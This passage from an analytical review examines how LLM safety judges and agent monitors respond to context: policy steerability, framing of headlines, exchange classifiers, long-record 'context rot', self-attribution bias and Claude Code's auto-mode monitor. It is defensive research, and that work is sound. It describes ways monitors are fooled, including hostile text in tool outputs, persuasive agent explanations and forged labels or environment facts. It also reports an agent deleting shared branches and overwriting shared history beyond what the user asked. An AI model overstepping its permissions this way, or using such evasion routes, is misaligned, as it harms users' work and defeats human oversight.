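The judges that Alloula and colleagues tested seem almost too stable by comparison. The researchers measured two properties. Sensitivity is the flip rate when an explanation is added and the safety policy stays the same:

sensitivity = (items whose verdict changes when the explanation is added) / (all items).

Steerability is the corresponding rate when the policy changes and everything else stays the same:

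steerability = (items whose verdict changes under the new policy) / (all items).

Like any flip rate, these two numbers don't measure whether the changes are right. The ideal steerability depends on how many correct labels the new policy changes. If it changes 15% of them, a judge that was always right under the old policy should change its verdicts on exactly those cases.

Correct explanations raised average F1 by 0.06 on 194 English requests about recent events and slang. In a second collection of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explaining regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges already understood the terms. GPT-OSS-20B gained 0.09 on the recent terms, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the explanations.

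The judges adapted poorly to changes in the safety policy they were given. One alternative policy treated anything about self-harm as safe and anything sexual as unsafe, and another treated even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, these policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the original policy from the prompt barely changed accuracy, which suggests the judges were applying the idea of safety they learned in training.

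The judges could follow an unfamiliar policy when it did not conflict with that idea. Under a policy in which only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified more than 95% of sports texts correctly. Two guardrails, Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron, did much worse.

Changing the labels helped too. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" and did not mention safety, steerability more than doubled. Accuracy under the alternative policies rose in eight of ten comparisons but fell from 68% to 49% in one, so some of the additional changes were wrong.

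Weng and colleagues found judges much more responsive to policy changes. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". Their two policies covered the same risks and differed only in how serious a violation had to be, whereas Alloula's policies contradicted common ideas of which subjects are dangerous. Weng and colleagues also deliberately included many cases where the strict and lenient human labels differed, and a judge should change its verdict on those.

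A judge that responds to real changes in a policy can also respond to cosmetic ones. Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions to the front without changing their meaning. This changed 9.1% of one judge's verdicts, on top of the share that differed between identical runs.

### Strong and weak priors

Alloula and colleagues explain both properties through the judge's priors, the beliefs it acquired in training. One prior is about what a request means, and an explanation can change it. The other is about whether a request with that meaning is safe, and a new policy has to overcome that prior. A prior is weak if the judge is unsure and strong if it is nearly certain.

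Equally strong evidence can change an unsure judge's verdict but leave a confident judge's verdict the same. Suppose an explanation multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by four. A judge that starts with odds of 2 to 3 (40%) ends with 8 to 3 (73%), so its verdict changes from harmless to harmful. A judge that starts with odds of 1 to 99 (1%) ends with 4 to 99 (about 4%), so its verdict is still harmless.

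The researchers used the frequency of each request's rarest word in a large collection of web text as a rough measure of the judges' prior knowledge. Verdicts changed more often when that word was rarer. They also changed about twice as often in the set of requests about recent terms as in the multilingual set.

The measure fails when a common phrase gains a new meaning. "Learn Chinese" has become a taunt aimed at athletes who play badly, implying that they will end up on a team in China. Explaining the new meaning did not change any judge's verdict on a request that contained the phrase. The judges may have been confident in the ordinary meaning, or they may have considered the request safe under either meaning.

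The account of policies is less certain, because the researchers did not measure the judges' confidence directly. The neutral labels support it, since they kept the task the same and removed only the association with safety. Sensitivity and steerability were also largely unrelated across judges, as expected if they depend on different priors.

Low steerability can help security, because a judge that ignores the operator's new policy may also ignore a forged policy that an attacker inserts into its input. It does not protect the judge from misleading information about the item itself, which acts on the other prior.

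### Why irrelevant definitions did little

In Alloula's tests, adding definitions that belonged to other requests barely changed F1, whereas adding documents in other tests changed 3% to 24% of guardrails' verdicts on harmful queries. These results can both be true because the experiments differed in what and how much they added, which items they used and how they measured the effect.

Unlike a definition of an unrelated slang term, the earlier scores in Kapetanovic's study and the expert's note in Brown's study hinted at the verdict, and judges moved towards them. When Brown and colleagues varied the note, stating that the work contained an error had far more effect than asking the judge to check for one. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler of the same length. A message about consequences falls somewhere between the unrelated definition and the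 hints, because it concerns the grade but doesn't indicate the answer.

Length also matters. A definition of a sentence or two leaves the request as a large part of the input, so it dilutes the request less than several encyclopaedia passages do. If dilution causes most of the guardrails' misses, short irrelevant definitions should cause few of them.

The effect also depends on how close an item is to the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose a message about consequences multiplies the judge's odds that an item is harmful by 0.7, although it should not affect them. Only items with original odds between 1 and 1/0.7 = 1.43, or probabilities between 50% and 59%, will flip from "unsafe" to "safe". Borderline answers are more likely to fall in that range than overtly harmful ones, which fits the larger shifts that Gupta and colleagues found for borderline answers.

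F1 can also stay the same while many verdicts change. The collection about recent terms has 61 unsafe requests and 133 safe ones. Suppose that a judge catches 40 of the unsafe requests and wrongly flags 20 of the safe ones:

F1 = (2 × 40) / (2 × 40 + 20 + 21) = 0.66.

Suppose an irrelevant definition changes 40 of the judge's 194 verdicts, or 21%. The judge now misses 10 unsafe requests it used to catch and catches 10 it used to miss. It also clears 10 safe requests it used to flag and flags 10 it used to clear. F1 is still 0.66. An attacker who can try several contexts needs only one unsafe request to go from caught to missed.

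Alloula and colleagues found that explanations left the average F1 on the multilingual requests about the same, but some verdicts still flipped, though fewer than 30%. The shifts that Gupta and colleagues report can also hide flipped verdicts, because they are net figures in which opposite changes cancel out.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a similar pattern when judges checked answers to questions. Prompt design rarely affected accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Such a shift matters for a monitor even if accuracy stays the same, because it can change the balance between false alarms and missed harm.

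Llama Guard 4 was both rigid and easily swayed. It had trouble applying the policy about ball sports, yet had the highest flip rate on queries when She and colleagues added documents. A developer who tests only whether a guardrail sticks to its own definition of safety could therefore miss how easily surrounding text changes its verdicts.

### News headlines and the articles beneath them

A monitor may also have to judge an event from someone else's description of it. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote several Chinese headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events. One was neutral, and others used emotional or positive wording. Models from four Chinese developers rated, from one to five, how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was.

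The severity ratings are the better test of a context effect. An emotional headline may really be more misleading than a neutral one, so the first rating should sometimes change. The event stays the same, so its severity should not depend on the wording. The table shows the change in severity compared with the neutral headline, and how far that bias shrank when the model also received the article:

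| Model | Emotional headline | Positive headline | Reduction in bias with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

The article reduced the effect substantially but did not remove it in any model. If the reductions apply equally to the emotional headlines, about 0.16 to 0.35 points of the increase remain.

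Some of that increase may not have been a framing error, because the emotional headlines also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones, which changed the information as well as the wording. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge this, and also that they did not calculate confidence intervals or use a statistical model that accounts for repeated ratings of the same event. The agreement between the four models makes the direction of the effect more credible than its exact size.

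The wording also affected people. Twenty volunteers rated headlines with a negative verb 0.76 points more misleading than neutral ones, while the difference for the models ranged from 0.33 to 1.06 points. The comparison does not cover severity, and the group of volunteers was small.

Adding the article helped even though it made the input much longer, whereas adding Wikipedia passages made guardrails miss more harmful queries. The article probably helped because it contained evidence about the event being rated, so the models could rely on more than the headline. The Wikipedia passages contained nothing that could help a guardrail judge the query.

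## How much context to give a monitor of AI systems

A monitor that watches an AI agent needs context that bears on its verdict, as the article bore on verdicts about the headlines. An agent that deletes a file may be doing its job or sabotaging somebody's work, and often only the surrounding record shows which. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code, a programming agent, to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a project). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The same deletion would have been fine if the user had explicitly asked for it.

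*ORBIT* (2026) describes a monitor that receives only the agent's current message or command. Earlier parts of the conversation can't mislead it, but it also doesn't receive the user's request.

Messages can be hard to judge without the surrounding conversation. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, picked 100 difficult messages from chat groups linked to cybercrime and asked language models to explain them. GPT-OSS-120B explained 37 correctly from the message alone and 58 when given the 20 messages before it and the 20 after. People given the same 40 surrounding messages explained only about five correctly. With the full history, web searches and help from a language model, they explained about 63, so some of the context a monitor needs may lie outside the conversation.

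### Judging the whole exchange

Anthropic's filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show how context can help a monitor. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the user's prompt and another, which never saw the prompt, for the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in that design. Users could split a request into pieces that looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt.

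Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Testers then tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious holes | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
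|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the number of holes per attempt, but with so few holes this is weak evidence. If the first two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still come out at least this far ahead by chance about a quarter of the time. The last two systems also read the whole exchange and did at least as well, but they used newer models, so context may not explain all of the improvement.

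The exchange classifier used 50% more compute because a larger model had to read the answers. The later systems offset that increase by screening all traffic with a method that needs little compute and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final system, the first screen is a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

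Reading the prompt helps the monitor even though the attacker writes it, because the prompt has to tell the model how to disguise the answer. The attacker can still surround these instructions with harmless text, which made guardrails miss many harmful requests in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

### What one transcript cannot settle

A monitor can't answer some questions even if it reads the whole conversation. Suppose an assistant gives customer A an address, and the monitor has to decide whether it belongs to customer B instead. If A's and B's addresses look equally plausible, the monitor can't tell from the transcript which one the assistant gave.

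Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the limit exactly. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of transcripts from clean runs and *P*₁ the distribution from runs with a leak. The total variation distance TV between them is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any monitor that reads one transcript,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁),

where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean answers passed. At a distance of 0 no monitor can do better than 50%, and at 0.5 the limit is 75%.

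When one run doesn't show whether an answer used another customer's data, the operator can repeat the request with that data changed. If the answer changes too, it depended on data it should not have used. Language models that compared two real runs reached a balanced accuracy of 90.0%, while models that only imagined the second run reached 50.4%.

How many leaks the monitor catches and how much clean traffic it flags depend on how much of the answer it compares. Comparing only the requested item caught 99.7% of leaks in that item but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Comparing the whole answer caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because a model's wording varies from run to run.

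Xu also found that monitors often fail to use the evidence they have. When the leaked value was clearly the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address, a 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models caught an average of 60.9%. In a related test, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%. An operator whose monitor misses too much may therefore improve it more by clarifying its instructions than by adding context.

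### Long records

An agent that works for hours can produce a record of more than 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, placed harmless coding sessions before records in which an agent did something dangerous. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first, leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original records. Monitors did worst when the dangerous action was in the middle of the record.

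Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts to keep false alarms below 2% on clean records, but did not measure the rate precisely. Comparisons of one model at different lengths are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models.

More reasoning usually helped. So did checking the record at several points, when a dangerous action was still recent, but this means reading the early part again and again. If a session has 100 equally long steps and the monitor rereads everything after each one, it reads

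1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050

steps instead of 100, unless it can reuse earlier computation. Reminders inserted throughout the record to look for dangerous actions cost less, but they helped only with obvious attacks.

### Who seems to have acted

A monitor's verdict can also depend on where the action appears in the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of actions that a user's message presented in a fresh conversation with their ratings of actions in their own turns. When GPT-5 rated its own code, its AUC for telling working solutions from broken ones was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the code was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn.

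Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same code with an AUC of 0.99 even when the conversation made the code look like its own. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' actions could therefore miss the problem. Explicitly stating who had written the code typically changed average ratings by less than half a point out of ten, and a larger reasoning budget did not consistently help.

The remedy is for the monitor to judge the action in a fresh conversation. This takes more computation, because the monitor can no longer reuse the agent's processing of the earlier text.

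### Who can write each part of the record

The operator must also choose which parts of the record to show the monitor. Each part can mislead it in the hands of whoever writes that part:

| Part of the record | Who can write it | How the operator can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | The operator and anyone with access to the settings | Compare them with a protected copy |
| User's messages | The user, or another agent that delegates a task | Authenticate the user and trace delegated tasks back to a person |
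| Retrieved documents | Their authors, including outsiders | Record the source and check the content against others |
| Tool outputs | The tool, outsiders whose content it returns, and sometimes the agent | Repeat the query independently |
| Agent's explanations | The agent, under the influence of everything it has read | Compare them with its actions and the logs |
| System logs | The logging software, and the agent if it has write access | Keep them where the agent can add or change nothing |

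Most of these checks establish where a text came from but not whether it is true, so an authenticated user can still lie about why they want something.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a monitor to approve or block the agent's riskier actions. The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent sends to other programs. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action, and removes tool outputs because they may contain an outsider's instructions. Adding both back made the monitor worse on a test set of risky actions. Given only the tool calls, the monitor missed the fewest risky actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

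This choice also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

Other evidence on how much to show a monitor is mixed. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that monitors often do better with less information about the agent. But *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor improved when it could read the agent's reasoning.

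An operator can use two monitors to learn from an agent's reasoning without letting a persuasive explanation clear a dangerous command. The first judges the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. The second reads the reasoning and can raise an alarm, but never cancel one, so it can still catch a command that looks harmless until the reasoning reveals its purpose. The drawback is more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of actions and their errors never overlap, together they wrongly flag 0.8%.

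### Approval that the user did not give

Auto mode's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but treated something in the session as permission. For example, after a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the monitor let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The user's request was relevant context, but the monitor gave it too much weight.

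Delegation can create the same false impression. When one agent hands a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as a user message, so everything in the task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, then checks the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results.

Spammers used context attacks on working email filters two decades ago, but there seems to be no documented case of a deliberate one on a deployed monitor of an AI system. Invited testers found the holes in Anthropic's weapons filters, and the misses in Claude Code came from ordinary work. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a monitor that misses an attack raises no alarm.

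### Labels and protected records

The operator's software can label each part of the record with its source. These labels are easy to add, but the monitor may not give them the right weight. In tests by She and colleagues, telling guardrails to ignore retrieved documents brought only limited gains. The software also has to keep its labels distinct from the text, since anyone can type a false label into a document.

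Facts from a source that the agent cannot edit are harder to forge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave its monitor more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and what unsaved work a command might destroy, along with rules for handling data. After these changes, the monitor missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%.

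On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the added context helped much more than it hurt. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

These facts can mislead the monitor if the agent can change their source. For example, an agent that can change a repository's settings can also change the facts the monitor receives about it. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts matter for each kind of harm and build software to collect them.

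### Judging twice

A monitor can judge each item with and without its context and send disagreements for a closer check. At the average flip rates that She and colleagues found, 10.9% for harmful queries and about 14% for harmless ones, 100,000 requests of which 1% are harmful would produce

1,000 × 0.109 = 109 disagreements on harmful requests, and

99,000 × 0.14 = 13,860 on harmless ones.

Fewer than one disagreement in a hundred would concern a harmful request. Ordinary traffic should do better, because the harmless queries came from tests that deliberately use requests that look harmful. The table shows how much depends on the flip rate for harmless requests:

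| Flip rate on harmless requests | Disagreements on harmless requests | Share of all disagreements that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 13,860 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 990 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 52% |

Checking only the requests that the monitor flags without context but passes with context would not help much. About 91 of the 109 harmful requests fit this pattern, but so did about 9,300 harmless ones, roughly two-thirds of all the harmless requests.

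People may also be poor at the closer check. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Dedicated reviewers might be more careful, but they too would have to stay patient through thousands of false alarms.

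The block rates of the monitors that Martin and Roger tested fell in longer sessions, but auto mode's did not. Auto mode reads a much shorter version of the record, which may explain the difference. The sessions it monitored may also have been much shorter.

A stronger model is a more practical second judge. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went to a larger classifier, close to the 14% of requests that would produce disagreements here. Judging every request twice would still roughly double the cost of the first check and would not catch harmful requests that the monitor misses both times.

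Judging an action twice, with and without its context, works best when the context is irrelevant. If a user asks an agent to delete something, the deletion can look dangerous on its own but harmless alongside the request. Disagreement between the two judgments then shows only that the context matters, and someone still has to decide whether to believe that context.

### Training on pairs

A developer can instead train the monitor to give the same verdict on inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six guardrails this way, using reworded versions of the answers the guardrails judged. They did not vary the context around the answers, so their results do not show how well such training protects against context attacks.

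The method gives all versions of an answer a common target score *p̂* and penalises the guardrail for the average distance from it:

loss = (1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|,

where *p*ᵢ is the guardrail's safety score for version *i*. The choice of target matters, because a guardrail can become consistent by calling everything safe. When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the target, verdicts flipped less but accuracy fell. They did better with a target that leans towards the less safe scores when a few versions score unusually high.

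With that target, the training reduced sensitivity to rewording by about 58% on average. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, a relative gain of about 2.5%. But the gains did not carry over fully to unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the share of confidently unsafe answers with at least one reworded version that flipped the verdict fell from 58% to 37%, while the share for confidently safe answers rose from 6.5% to 10%.

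The same loss would work on one answer repeated in many different surroundings, much as Huynh and colleagues trained a vision-language model with irrelevant images. The training set would also need pairs where the context should change the verdict, such as a deletion the user requested and the same deletion without a request. Otherwise the monitor could learn to ignore context altogether, and removing context had already made an object detector perform worse.

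Someone has to label those pairs correctly, and the training may not carry over to new kinds of attack. When Martin and Roger trained a model on long records with simple dangerous commands inserted, it became much better at finding similar commands but did not improve significantly at detecting subtler sabotage.

### Monitors with different views

Two monitors can make up for each other's mistakes if they make different ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less on how to rank attacks than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the scores of the probe and a small classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone, with the refusal rate for ordinary requests held at 0.1%. The probe adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the protected model's internals.

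Claude Code uses two monitors. One scans tool outputs for hostile instructions before the agent reads them, and the other judges the agent's actions without seeing those outputs. Hostile instructions in a tool output therefore succeed only if they get past the first monitor and then lead the agent to an action that the second one accepts.

The benefit of adding a second monitor depends on how independent the two monitors' errors are. If each misses 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they always miss the same ones. An attacker who knows both monitors will look for attacks that both miss, just as attackers forged whole scenes to get past coherence checks.
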